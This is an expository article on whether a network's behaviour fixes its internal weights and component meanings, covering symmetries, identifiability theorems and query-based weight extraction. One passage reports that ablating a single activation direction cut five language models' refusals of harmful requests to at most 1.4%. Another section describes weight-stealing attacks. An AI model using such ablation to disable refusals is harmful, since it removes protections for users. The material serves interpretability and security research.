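# Does a neural network's input-output behaviour fix the meaning of its internal components?

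## What does it mean to ask whether behaviour fixes the meaning of a network's parts?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called neurons, joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts those strengths until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network takes an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, and returns an output, such as a label or the next word. Its behaviour is the output it gives for each possible input. The hidden neurons lie between the input and the output, and an ordinary user never sees their values.

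Researchers often attach meanings to the parts between a network's input and output. They report, for example, that one neuron responds to faces, or that a few attention heads (the units in a language model that carry information from one word to another) determine which name comes next in a sentence. Any internal part that could be described this way counts as a component, whether it is a neuron, an attention head, a group of these, or a direction in activation space (a weighted mixture of the neurons in a layer). But two networks can behave identically on every input and still differ inside. The question is how much of a network's inside follows from its behaviour, and whether anything that doesn't follow can still be part of what the components mean.

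The answer matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithm a trained network carries out, because its claims are about the network's internals. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *The price of knowing how a network computes* that it also matters to safety auditors, who want to know whether a hidden mechanism lies behind harmless-looking outputs, and to people who assess machines for consciousness, who look for the internal organisation that scientific theories associate with experience.

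### From weights to functions

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons that receive the same input x form a layer. A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b computes max(0, Wx + b), entry by entry, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer computes only Wx + b, without applying the function. The word "weights" usually covers the biases too.

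For a fixed architecture (how many layers, and how many neurons in each), every setting θ of the weights yields one function f<sub>θ</sub>. The realization map takes θ to f<sub>θ</sub>. Two networks are functionally equivalent when they give the same output on every input. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) defines the fibre of θ as the set of all weight settings in the architecture that compute the same function as θ.

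One hidden neuron is enough to see a fibre at work. Take the two networks

2·max(0, 3x − 1)  and  6·max(0, x − 1/3).

| Input x | Output of both networks | Hidden activation in the first | Hidden activation in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5/3 |

Dividing the first network's incoming weight and bias by 3 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 3 gives the second network. The output stays the same because max(0, λz) = λ·max(0, z) for every positive λ. The whole fibre consists of the networks with incoming weight t, bias −t/3 and outgoing weight 6/t, for any positive t. Behaviour fixes the point x = 1/3 where the function bends and the slope of 6 beyond it, but does not determine t. The hidden activation at x = 1 is 2t/3, so it can be any positive number.

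Rescaling a neuron in this way preserves the function in every ReLU network, and so does reordering the neurons within a layer. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) calls these changes trivial symmetries. It calls a weight setting identifiable when its fibre contains only its reordered and rescaled copies. The function then determines the weights up to those symmetries. The one-neuron network above is identifiable in this sense, although its hidden activation at x = 1 could have been a thousandth or a million without changing the function.

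A hidden symmetry is a change of weights that preserves the function but is not a reordering or a rescaling. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) cite a small example in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The neurons max(0, 0·x + 0) and max(0, 0·x − 1) both output zero everywhere, but no rescaling turns a bias of 0 into −1.

### The invariance thesis

Flyxion (2026) gives the boldest answer to the question about meaning in the pseudonymous essay *The Geometry of What Is Learned*, which claims that "meaning is invariant under implementation". This invariance thesis holds that a network's meaning is exactly what all functionally equivalent networks share. On this view, the two one-neuron networks mean the same thing, and the difference between an activation of 2 and one of 2/3 is like the difference between a length in feet and the same length in metres. Flyxion counts the study of individual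 neurons among the practices that mistake a feature of the coordinates for a feature of what the network has learned.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a more guarded version in his online notebook, on the page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023). He treats two weight matrices as equivalent when they produce the same mapping from inputs to outputs, and observes that we can identify at most the equivalence class, which is another term for the fibre. That claim concerns estimation, and what he says about interpretation is conditional. In a purely linear network, one without max(0, z) or any other nonlinearity, a hidden layer can be multiplied by any invertible matrix as long as the next layer undoes it, so the neurons can be mixed together freely. If something similar holds for real networks, he suggests, then unit 37 may represent Nonna Anna's face in one network while no single unit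 does in a completely equivalent one, and it would be luck to find the network where one unit does.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, calculated which invertible matrices can pass through a network's nonlinearity, meaning that applying the matrix before the nonlinearity is equivalent to applying some invertible matrix after it. For ReLU, only matrices that reorder neurons and rescale them by positive factors qualify. They speculate that this may justify interpreting individual neurons, since these symmetries never mix one neuron with another. Shalizi writes that their suggestion sounds backwards to him, but that he needs to think again in light of their findings.

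The disagreement is easier to follow after splitting the invariance thesis into three claims:

(a) From behaviour alone, an observer can estimate only quantities that are constant on each fibre.

(b) Weight norms (measures of the overall size of the weights), single weights and activations are not constant on fibres.

(c) Whatever an observer cannot estimate from behaviour is no part of the network's meaning.

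Claim (a) follows from the definitions. Two weight settings in the same fibre give the same answer to every query, so any procedure that uses only those answers must return the same estimate for both. If the quantity being estimated differs between them, the estimate is wrong for at least one, however much data or computing power the procedure uses.

Flyxion treats "can be estimated from input-output data" and "constant on fibres" as equivalent conditions, but only the first implies the second. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, use the standard definition from causal inference, under which a quantity is identifiable if any two models that fit the assumptions and yield the same data also yield the same value of the quantity. They prove that every identifiable quantity has an estimator that works given perfect knowledge of the data distribution. But this estimator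 may be discontinuous, so that the slightest error in the data can throw it far off. For example, functionally equivalent networks always have the same number of points at which their function bends, but any finite set of measurements can miss a small enough bend between two test inputs.

Claim (a) also depends on the assumptions mentioned in the definition. It concerns an observer who knows the network's behaviour and architecture but nothing about where the weights came from. An observer who also knew that training always left the incoming weight equal to 1 could work out the second network's weights and hidden activation from its outputs.

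Claim (b) is technical, and its truth depends on the architecture and on which quantity is meant. In the one-neuron example, the size of the activation varies along the fibre, but other properties stay the same. In every copy, the neuron is inactive at x = 0 and active at x = 1, and its activation at x = 2 is two and a half times its activation at x = 1. Given the architecture, behaviour therefore fixes the fact that this neuron is active when x exceeds 1/3. Linear networks allow far more freedom. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) took a two-layer linear network whose task was to place items in a hierarchy. Among the weight settings that solve the task perfectly, they chose one for which the hidden activations of the items trace the outline of an elephant. So "activations are not constant on fibres" can mean anything from a change of scale to an almost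 complete change in the activations.

Claim (c) is philosophical and does not follow from any theorem about fibres. Flyxion reaches it by defining the "semantic content" of a weight setting as the function that the setting computes. The term can be defined that way, but the definition may not capture what people mean when they say that a neuron represents a face, so one can accept (a) and (b) while rejecting (c).

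### What an observer may do

Flyxion also describes meaning as what remains after exhausting all possible observations, but the observations in the accompanying theorem are pairs of inputs and outputs. An engineer with a copy of the network can do much more than observe these pairs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will not tell them apart, but a magnet will, so what an observer can identify depends on the interactions available.

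The observer with the least information has only a finite test set, and cannot establish even that two networks compute the same function. On the inputs −1, 0 and 0.2, for example, the network 2·max(0, 3x − 1) is indistinguishable from one that outputs zero everywhere. A matching test score establishes even less. In an experiment from *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of networks with different training histories were given the same further training. In 16 of 20 pairs the two accuracies came to match, but the matched networks still disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) singles out as particularly interesting the question of whether finitely many well-chosen inputs can ever be enough to recover the weights, up to reordering and rescaling.

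An observer who knows the output on every input knows the behaviour completely, and can tell apart any two networks that are not functionally equivalent. Within a fibre this observer is stuck. He and colleagues built a precise instance out of noisy units. One network is recurrent, meaning that its units feed back into one another, and the other is a one-way chain. At a chosen delay after the input, both give every output with exactly the same probability. Yet the recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, a measure that one theory identifies with consciousness, and the chain has none. Trials that set the input and read the output at that delay carry zero evidence about which network is which, however many of them one runs. (The equivalence holds for that delay only, so this is a narrower sense of behaviour than outputs under all conditions.)

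Interventions can distinguish networks that have the same input-output behaviour. To intervene is to set an internal activation to a chosen value and observe the output. When the hidden activation in the one-neuron networks is set to 1, the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 6. A popular variant, the interchange intervention, replaces an activation with the one that the same network has on a different input. It does not distinguish these two networks, since both output 10 when the activation from x = 2 replaces the activation from x = 1. This is arguably a virtue, because conclusions from such experiments do not depend on the arbitrary scale t. Interchange interventions can still distinguish other functionally equivalent networks. Suppose one network computes max(0, x) with a single neuron and has a second neuron with outgoing weight zero, while another network splits the work between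 two neurons, each with outgoing weight one half. Replacing the first neuron's activation from x = 1 with its activation from x = 2 makes the first network output 2 and the second output 1.5.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues about structural causal models, which are systems of equations that compute each variable from its causes. For almost all such models, data from passive observation do not determine the effects of interventions. He and colleagues provide a practical example with five language models that refused between 65 and 91% of a set of harmful requests. Removing a single direction from the models' activations reduced refusals to at most 1.4%, an effect that could not have been inferred from the original refusal rates.

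Further training is a less obvious test. As Zhao and colleagues point out, two weight settings related by a symmetry have the same error but can have different gradients, and the gradient determines how training changes the weights. If both one-neuron networks take one step of gradient descent on a new example (input 1, target output 5), with step size 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss, the first network's output at x = 1 moves from 4 to about 4.12 and the second's to about 4.73, although the two were functionally equivalent before the step. Reordered copies, by contrast, remain reordered copies under the same training, so their outputs stay equal.

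Reading the weights gives access to everything in the network, including every activation on any input. Even partial access can distinguish two networks in few trials. For the noisy pair that no input-output trial could separate, He and colleagues calculate that recording one interior unit yields odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units yields the same odds in about four. The weights also reveal the order in which a programmer happened to list the neurons, which hardly anyone would count as part of what a network means.

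## Does a network's function determine its weights?

For many networks, the function determines the weights up to a known list of changes that never affect the output. The list is short for tanh networks, for which mathematicians settled the question in the 1990s under certain conditions on the weights. In almost every ReLU architecture, the function determines the weights of some networks up to reordering and rescaling the neurons. The weights of other ReLU networks can also be changed in further ways without affecting the output, even though none of their neurons is redundant. For deep transformers, the full list is still unknown.

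### Changes that leave the function alone

The n neurons of a hidden layer can be put in any of n! orders without changing the output, and each ReLU neuron has a free scale, as in the one-neuron example. A tanh neuron has no free scale, because stretching its input changes the shape of the tanh curve. It does have a free sign, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and reversing the sign of the neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights therefore leaves the output unchanged. A single layer of ten tanh neurons has 2<sup>10</sup> × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent weight settings.

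These changes work whatever the weights are. Others need a coincidence. If a ReLU neuron stays inactive on every input, its outgoing weights can take any value. If two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so 3 and 4 do as well as 7 and 0. In both cases the network has a neuron to spare, since one could delete the dead neuron or merge the duplicates. But spare neurons are not the only source of freedom. For any number c,

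max(0, x − c) − max(0, c − x) + c = x.

Two ReLU neurons that switch at x = c can together compute the function x for any value of c, so c cannot be determined from the output. Both neurons are needed, because no single ReLU neuron can compute x.

### Inside an attention head

Attention heads have much more freedom. At each position in the text, a transformer holds a vector x, which has 768 numbers in a small model. The head multiplies x by a matrix W<sub>Q</sub> to get a "query" and by W<sub>K</sub> to get a "key", each with perhaps 64 numbers. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the "values" W<sub>V</sub>x, and a fourth matrix, W<sub>O</sub>, maps the average back to 768 numbers.

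The scores depend on W<sub>Q</sub> and W<sub>K</sub> only through the product W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>K</sub>. So one can pick any invertible 64 × 64 matrix S, replace W<sub>Q</sub> with SW<sub>Q</sub> and W<sub>K</sub> with (S<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>W<sub>K</sub>, and S cancels:

(SW<sub>Q</sub>)<sup>T</sup>(S<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>W<sub>K</sub> = W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>S<sup>T</sup>(S<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>W<sub>K</sub> = W<sub>Q</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>K</sub>.

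Another invertible matrix fits between W<sub>V</sub> and W<sub>O</sub> in the same way. Each of the four weight matrices has 64 × 768 = 49,152 entries, so the head has 196,608 parameters, excluding biases. The two inserted matrices have 64<sup>2</sup> = 4,096 free entries each, so 8,192 of the head's parameters, or about 4%, are redundant. Morrow (2026) points out in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that the redundant share grows with the width of the head. It would reach one half for a single head as wide as the model.

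Although 4% is a small share, S can mix all 64 coordinates of the query, whereas reordering and rescaling the neurons in a ReLU layer never mixes them. The function therefore does not determine the role of any single coordinate.

Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which removes most of the freedom between query and key. It splits the 64 coordinates into 32 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position in the text, at a different rate for each pair. This puts a rotation between W<sub>Q</sub> and W<sub>K</sub> that depends on the distance between the two positions. The matrix S cancels only if it commutes with all of these rotations, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. Within each pair, only a rotation combined with a rescaling commutes, and specifying it takes two numbers, so the query-key freedom drops from 4,096 parameters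 to 64. Rotary encoding does not rotate the values, so their 4,096 parameters remain, for a total of 4,160.

In some models, several heads share one key matrix, so they must also share one S. Morrow calculates the effect for a layer of the language model Llama-2-70B, in which 64 heads of width 128 share eight key matrices. Sharing alone reduces the query-key redundancy from 1,048,576 parameters to 131,072. By the same formulas, rotary encoding reduces it further to 1,024.

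Some biases have no effect. A bias on the keys adds the same amount to all of a query's attention scores, and softmax gives the same output when all its inputs shift by the same amount. When Morrow trained a small language model on Shakespeare, the gradient for the key biases was zero to numerical precision throughout. In another run, he stopped every 200 steps and replaced each head's query and key matrices with a balanced pair that had the same product. The replacements moved the weights to another point in the fibre each time but made no difference to the overall loss.

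### Uniqueness for tanh networks

In a classic 1992 result, Héctor Sussmann proved that the function of a tanh network with one hidden layer determines its weights, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs, provided the network has no more neurons than it needs to compute that function. Suppose two such networks compute the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of tanh neurons that is zero on every input. Tanh neurons are linearly independent if none is constant and no two are equal or opposite, so a weighted sum of such neurons can be zero everywhere only if all its coefficients are zero. Each neuron of the first network must therefore cancel against a neuron of the second with the same incoming weights, up to sign.

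Charles Fefferman went further in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994). According to Grillo and Montúfar, he gave conditions under which a tanh network's output determines both its architecture and, up to the standard symmetries, its weights.

Vlačić and Bölcskei (2021) studied other activation functions by looking for identities in which a weighted sum of shifted and stretched copies of the function is constant. For tanh the relevant identity is tanh(z) + tanh(−z) = 0, which gives the sign flip. They showed that such identities generate every function-preserving change, except where a network contains a non-trivial part that outputs zero on every input. ReLU falls under this exception. According to Gegenfurtner and colleagues, Vlačić and Bölcskei indicate that a full account of ReLU networks would need further symmetries of a different type. ReLU neurons are also not linearly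 independent in the way that tanh neurons are. The identity for x above holds for every c, so the pair that switches at 0 and the pair that switches at 5 differ only by a constant. Sussmann's argument therefore fails for ReLU networks, which need a different one.

### Reading neurons off the creases

The graph of a ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces that meet along creases, where neurons switch on or off. With two inputs and one output, the graph looks like a folded sheet of paper.

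In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v contributes nothing on one side of the line w·x + b = 0 and v(w·x + b) on the other, so the slope of the function jumps along that line. The position of the line gives w and b up to a common factor, and the size of the jump gives v times the length of w. The neuron's scale and orientation (which side of the line is active) remain unknown. The scale doesn't affect the function, because multiplying w and b by a positive number can be offset by dividing v by the same number. Reversing the orientation keeps the same line and the same jump, because max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z, and the two versions differ only by the linear term z. The slopes of the function's linear pieces determine the orientation unless such terms cancel across neurons.

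A second hidden layer adds creases that bend. Consider the network

f(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = max(0, h<sub>1</sub> + 2h<sub>2</sub> − 1), where h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, x<sub>1</sub>) and h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, x<sub>2</sub>).

The two first-layer neurons switch along the coordinate axes. The second-layer neuron switches where h<sub>1</sub> + 2h<sub>2</sub> = 1. Below the horizontal axis h<sub>2</sub> is zero, so the second-layer neuron's crease is the vertical line x<sub>1</sub> = 1. Above the axis the crease follows the slanting line x<sub>1</sub> + 2x<sub>2</sub> = 1 up to the point (0, 1/2). To the left of that point h<sub>1</sub> is zero, and the crease continues as the horizontal line x<sub>2</sub> = 1/2. It bends twice, each time where it crosses the crease of a first-layer neuron.

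The bend also gives the weight of the connection. At (1, 0), the direction perpendicular to the second-layer crease changes from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The difference, (0, 2), is perpendicular to the crease of h<sub>2</sub>. Its length, 2, is the weight of h<sub>2</sub> in the second-layer neuron, relative to a weight of 1 for h<sub>1</sub>.

Rolnick and Kording (2020) built a reconstruction procedure on this geometry. When two creases from the same layer cross, both go straight on. When creases from different layers cross, the later one bends. So one can sort the creases into layers, read the first layer's weights from the straight ones, use the bends to get the weights into the second layer, and continue from there. (Whether this is practical when one can only query a network is a separate matter.)

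The procedure needs creases that are visible in the output and cross each other, and not every crease meets both conditions. In the example, the crease of h<sub>2</sub> is the horizontal axis, but the part to the left of x<sub>1</sub> = 1 is invisible because the second-layer neuron is inactive there and the output is zero. So only three crease segments meet at (1, 0), instead of the expected four. Grillo and Montúfar prove that three are enough in the typical case, because the segment that does not border a region of constant output belongs to the earlier layer. Here that segment is the visible part of the horizontal axis, which is correctly identified as the crease of h<sub>2</sub>, a first-layer neuron.

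A "typical" weight setting is a generic one, meaning that it avoids a certain finite list of exact coincidences, such as cancelling products of weights. Almost all weight settings are generic. Without that assumption, the function may not even determine which layer each crease comes from. Grillo and Montúfar give the example min(0, max(x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub> + 1, −x<sub>2</sub>)), whose three creases meet at (1, 0). For each crease, they write down a network in which that crease comes from the first layer and the other two come from the second.

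### Identifiable weights in almost every ReLU architecture

The crease argument led to several theorems, which differ in the architectures they cover and the strength of the uniqueness they prove. Phuong and Lampert published one in 2020, as did Rolnick and Kording, and Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick published another in 2023. Grillo and Montúfar compare the theorems by which alternative networks each one rules out.

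| Theorem | Networks it covers | Rivals it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Kording (2020) | Those whose creases are visible and cross between adjacent layers | Only rivals that meet the same conditions, and only up to the orientation of neurons in the last hidden layer |
| Phuong and Lampert (2020) | An open set in each architecture whose layers never get wider, with input and hidden widths of at least two | All generic rivals |
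| Grigsby and colleagues (2023) | An open set in each architecture whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input | Only rivals that meet Rolnick and Kording's conditions |
| Grillo and Montúfar (2026) | An open set in each architecture with input and hidden widths of at least two | All rivals in the architecture |

The last column matters because identifiability, as defined earlier, requires ruling out every alternative. A theorem that compares a network only with others whose creases are visible does not rule out a second network that computes the same function but whose creases are not all visible. Grillo and Montúfar also found an apparent gap in the 2023 construction. The construction makes the creases cross, but a later layer can be inactive near the crossing, in which case the crossing does not show in the output.

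Their own construction avoids this. They start with a bounded region of the input space and choose first-layer neurons whose creases run almost parallel through the region without meeting there. They orient the neurons so that at least one is active at every point, because a layer that is entirely inactive in part of the region outputs a constant there and erases all earlier creases in that part. They then choose a second-layer neuron whose crease crosses every first-layer crease inside the region, and make the other second-layer neurons slight variations on it. They add the next layer in the same way inside one of the pieces between the first-layer creases, where the network so far is linear.

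These conditions still hold after any sufficiently small change to the weights, so the weight settings that satisfy them form an open set. The crease argument rules out all generic rivals. Grillo and Montúfar handle the non-generic rivals by counting dimensions. Non-generic weights can compute only a lower-dimensional set of functions, so discarding the networks that compute one of these functions still leaves an open set of identifiable networks.

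The count rests on the functional dimension, which is the largest number of independent directions in which small changes to the parameters can move the function. (Formally, it is the highest rank that the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters can have, over all parameter settings and all finite sets of inputs.) For every architecture the theorem covers, it equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 6 + 3 weights and 3 + 1 biases, or 13 parameters. Each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function, which removes one dimension per neuron and leaves 10. Reordering the neurons does not lower the dimension, because it makes the weights jump instead of changing them continuously. The reduction is a tiny fraction of the total in larger networks. A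 network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs has 89,610 parameters and a functional dimension of 89,410.

A network's function can also constrain its depth. Grillo and Montúfar show that, for an open set of weights in each of these architectures, no network with fewer hidden layers and generic weights can compute the same function, however wide it is. This is because if one crease bends where it meets a second, and the second bends where it meets a third, the three must come from three different layers.

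The main theorem does not show that every trained network is identifiable. It guarantees an open set of identifiable parameters, which has some volume but might be a tiny part of the parameter space, and Grillo and Montúfar list its size among the open questions. The weights they construct are very special, and the proof gives no reason to think that training would find them. A single dead neuron makes a network non-identifiable. The theorem also does not cover architectures in which some hidden layer has only one neuron, because everything after that layer depends on a single number and the creases can no longer cross. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture, somewhat tentatively, that some of these architectures contain no identifiable network at all.

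### Hidden symmetries with no neuron to spare

A network's weights can be unidentifiable even when it has no spare neurons. The pair of neurons that computes x is an example, but a fragile one, since the slightest change to one neuron's incoming weights makes a crease appear. Some networks with two hidden layers remain unidentifiable after small changes to their weights.

Changing one sign in the earlier example is enough to produce one:

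f(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) = max(0, h<sub>1</sub> − 2h<sub>2</sub> − 1).

The output is now positive only if x<sub>1</sub> is greater than 1, so the first neuron can switch on at any value of x<sub>1</sub> up to 1. For any t from −1 upwards, replacing h<sub>1</sub> with max(0, x<sub>1</sub> + t) and the bias −1 with −1 − t leaves the function unchanged. With t = 1000, the neuron is active from x<sub>1</sub> = −1000. Both first-layer neurons are necessary, because the output depends on x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> separately. Unlike in the one-neuron network, behaviour does not determine the inputs on which the first neuron is active.

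This example has another, even odder symmetry. The network

max(0, max(0, x<sub>1</sub> − 2x<sub>2</sub>) − 2·max(0, −x<sub>2</sub>) − 1)

computes the same function too. Its second neuron is active when x<sub>2</sub> is negative instead of positive, and its first neuron responds to x<sub>1</sub> − 2x<sub>2</sub> instead of x<sub>1</sub>.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues found both symmetries and worked out exactly when they occur in networks with two hidden layers, the first having at least two neurons and no more than there are inputs. For generic weights, only the signs of the second layer's incoming weights and biases matter. The network fails to be identifiable in three cases:

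- Some second-layer neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias. First-layer activations are never negative, so this neuron is dead.
- Some second-layer neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias. It is always active and therefore acts as a linear function, and its bias can trade off against the bias of the output.
- There is one first-layer neuron to which every second-layer neuron gives a positive weight, while all their other weights and their biases are negative. This is what happens in the example, and it allows the first-layer neuron's crease to move.

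Before the change of sign, the network's second layer has weights 1 and 2 and bias −1. None of the three cases applies, so the original network is identifiable.

The conditions concern only signs, so one can estimate how often they hold. The bounds given by Gegenfurtner and colleagues imply that between 62% and 82% of weight settings are identifiable when both hidden layers have three neurons, and between 99.0% and 99.5% when both have ten. These are shares of the volume of a ball around zero in parameter space. Training doesn't pick weights evenly from such a ball, so the share among trained networks could be quite different. For the same class of networks, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two generic weight settings compute the same function.

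Grillo and Montúfar show that hidden symmetries without spare neurons exist in every architecture that has at least two hidden layers, at least four neurons in the last hidden layer and a width of at least two everywhere else, including the output. The mechanism is the same as in the attention head. If two neurons in the last hidden layer are always active, they act linearly, and their joint contribution to the output is a product of two matrices. This product stays the same when one matrix is multiplied by an invertible 2 × 2 matrix close enough to the identity and the other by its inverse. The 2 × 2 matrix has four free entries, of which two correspond to the neurons' own scales and the other two are hidden symmetries.

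A single neuron cannot replace the pair, because it supplies only one linear signal, while the two outputs can receive two independent ones. Grillo and Montúfar rule out less obvious reductions by counting dimensions again. The set of functions in this family has two fewer dimensions than the set of all functions the architecture can compute, while deleting any hidden neuron removes at least three. Smaller networks therefore cannot compute the whole family, and most of its members require every neuron they have. These networks also form an open set, so the same architecture contains both identifiable and non-identifiable networks, each with positive volume. With polynomial activation functions, by contrast, if one generic weight setting is identifiable, all generic ones are.

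Checking a deep ReLU network a few layers at a time cannot rule out hidden symmetries. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that some networks with three hidden layers are not identifiable, even though the first two layers are identifiable as a network of their own, and so are the second and third.

For example, let a and b be the activations of two first-layer neurons, and let the second layer compute u = max(0, a + b/2 − 1) and v = max(0, a/2 + b − 1). Suppose a third-layer neuron computes max(0, v − 3u − 2). If a and b could be any real numbers, u and v could take any non-negative values, and the neuron would be active at, say, u = 0 and v = 3. But a and b are ReLU activations and cannot be negative, so v is at most 2u + 1 and the neuron is dead. Studying the second and third layers in isolation would not reveal this. Redundancy can also arise within a single layer, through dead or duplicate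 neurons, but some of it exists only in the composition of layers.

### One attention layer and many

The question has a nearly complete answer for a single attention layer. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 theorem about attention without rotary encoding. The theorem assumes that all the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key product, which is true of almost all weight settings. Under these assumptions, two layers that give the same output on every sequence of input vectors have the same number of heads, and differ only in the order of the heads and in the invertible matrices inserted between query and key and between value and output. An older method of marking positions, which adds a fixed vector to each input, does not change these symmetries. The paper's new result is that with rotary encoding, the matrices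 between query and key must have the restricted form described above, one rotation and one rescaling per pair of coordinates, and no other symmetries remain.

The proof has the same structure as Sussmann's. Subtracting one layer from the other gives a sum of heads that is zero on every input. Tran and colleagues prove that heads with different scoring matrices are linearly independent, so each head in one layer must cancel with a head in the other.

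They also tested how much these symmetries matter between separately trained layers. They took six-layer image and text classifiers and retrained only the first attention layer, starting from different random weights each time. Then they moved in a straight line from one resulting weight setting to another and measured how much the loss rose along the way. Matching the order of the heads first still left between 62% and 91% of the rise in loss, depending on the task. Choosing suitable invertible matrices as well left only 7% to 12%, so symmetry accounted for most of the rise between these layers. When they retrained whole models on large datasets, though, the rise in loss remained whichever order of heads they tried. Those models may compute in different ways, or the alignment may have missed some symmetries.

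The second possibility remains open because the results for single layers do not imply a result for a deep transformer. In June 2026, Tran and colleagues knew of no work that gives all the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. Morrow's paper, from September, also treats attention one layer at a time. The theorems assume that a layer can receive any sequence of vectors, but a layer deep inside a model receives only what the earlier layers produce. In ReLU networks, this kind of restriction creates new symmetries, and there is no proof that it doesn't do the same in transformers.

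At least one known symmetry runs through an entire model. The layers of a transformer all read from the same vector at each position and add their results to it. If one rotates that vector where it enters the model and adjusts every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the output does not change. Tran and colleagues credit this observation to Theus and colleagues (2025) and note that it holds strictly only for models that use RMSNorm, a form of normalisation that divides the vector by a measure of its length. In a model of width 768, the rotation alone has 294,528 degrees of freedom.

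These theorems also require more than users of a language model can observe. The model accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, not arbitrary vectors, and its context window limits how many tokens it can take, so it has finitely many possible inputs. Grillo and Montúfar list identifiability from finitely many inputs as an open problem even for plain ReLU networks.

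## Can the weights be recovered in practice by querying the network?

Researchers have recovered almost all the weights of small trained ReLU networks by choosing inputs and reading the outputs. These networks had up to eight hidden layers, with only eight or sixteen neurons in each, and the deepest recoveries took hundreds of millions of queries or more. Identifiability theorems assume an observer who knows the exact output on every input, but a real observer gets finitely many outputs with a limited number of digits, and may see only a label such as "dog" or "cat".

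### Finding the creases

An observer who knows the architecture of the earlier one-neuron network, 2·max(0, 3x − 1), but not its weights can learn everything about it that its behaviour determines from four queries. Querying x = −1, 0, 2 and 3 returns 0, 0, 10 and 16, and the last two outputs lie on a line of slope 6 that reaches zero at x = 1/3.

To extract a larger network, an attacker searches for creases, which give each neuron's incoming weights up to a scaling factor. A separate step finds the sign of that factor, which determines the side of the crease on which the neuron is active. The attacker then uses the recovered layer to work on the next one.

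Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced this approach in 2020. They recovered a network with 100,000 parameters, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, from about 3 million queries in under an hour. They could see the network's raw outputs, the numbers from which a classifier picks its label. But according to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), the time needed to find the signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and the method rarely got past three layers. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez and colleagues found the signs in polynomial time and reported extracting a network with 1.2 million parameters. Liu and colleagues point out that this experiment assumed the weights were already known up to sign, and that no method at the time could recover them in the deeper layers.

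Recovering the weights is difficult partly because errors carry over from layer to layer. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) prove that the sine of the angle between a neuron's estimated and true weight vectors is at most 2ε/δ, provided that exact measurements would determine the direction. The term ε combines the measurement error with the error inherited from earlier layers, and δ is small when the measurements nearly repeat one another. If δ is 0.001 and ε is one millionth, the sine can be as large as 0.002, and this error then contributes to ε in the next layer.

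### Weights that the creases miss

Liu and colleagues traced the failures in deeper layers to two further causes. The attack often had too few independent measurements to solve for a neuron's weights, and creases from later layers could be mistaken for creases from the layer under attack. After correcting for both, they ran the whole attack on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, using only raw outputs computed with 64-bit arithmetic. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, they used about 930 million queries to recover 99.90% of the effective weights, those that can influence the output somewhere in the region tested.

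The overall percentage makes the attack look more successful than it was, because about 98% of that network's weights are in its first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In the third to eighth layers, the attack recovered between 90% and 95% of the effective weights. The reconstructed network's output was within 0.04% of the original's on about three quarters of inputs, but the 0.1% missing overall mattered on the rest. With sixteen neurons per layer instead of eight, the attack got no further than the seventh layer, where it found only 12 of the 16 neurons, with low precision.

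Some of the missing weights would have turned up with more queries, but others cannot be found at the neuron's own crease. Suppose that a second-layer neuron computes

max(0, h<sub>1</sub> + 5h<sub>2</sub> − 0.5), where h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, x) and h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, x − 1).

The neuron switches on at x = 0.5, where h<sub>2</sub> is still zero, so measurements at that crease contain no information about the weight 5. Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable. But the weight still affects the network's behaviour, since it raises the neuron's slope from 1 to 6 at x = 1. The limitation is in the extraction method, and later work overcame it.

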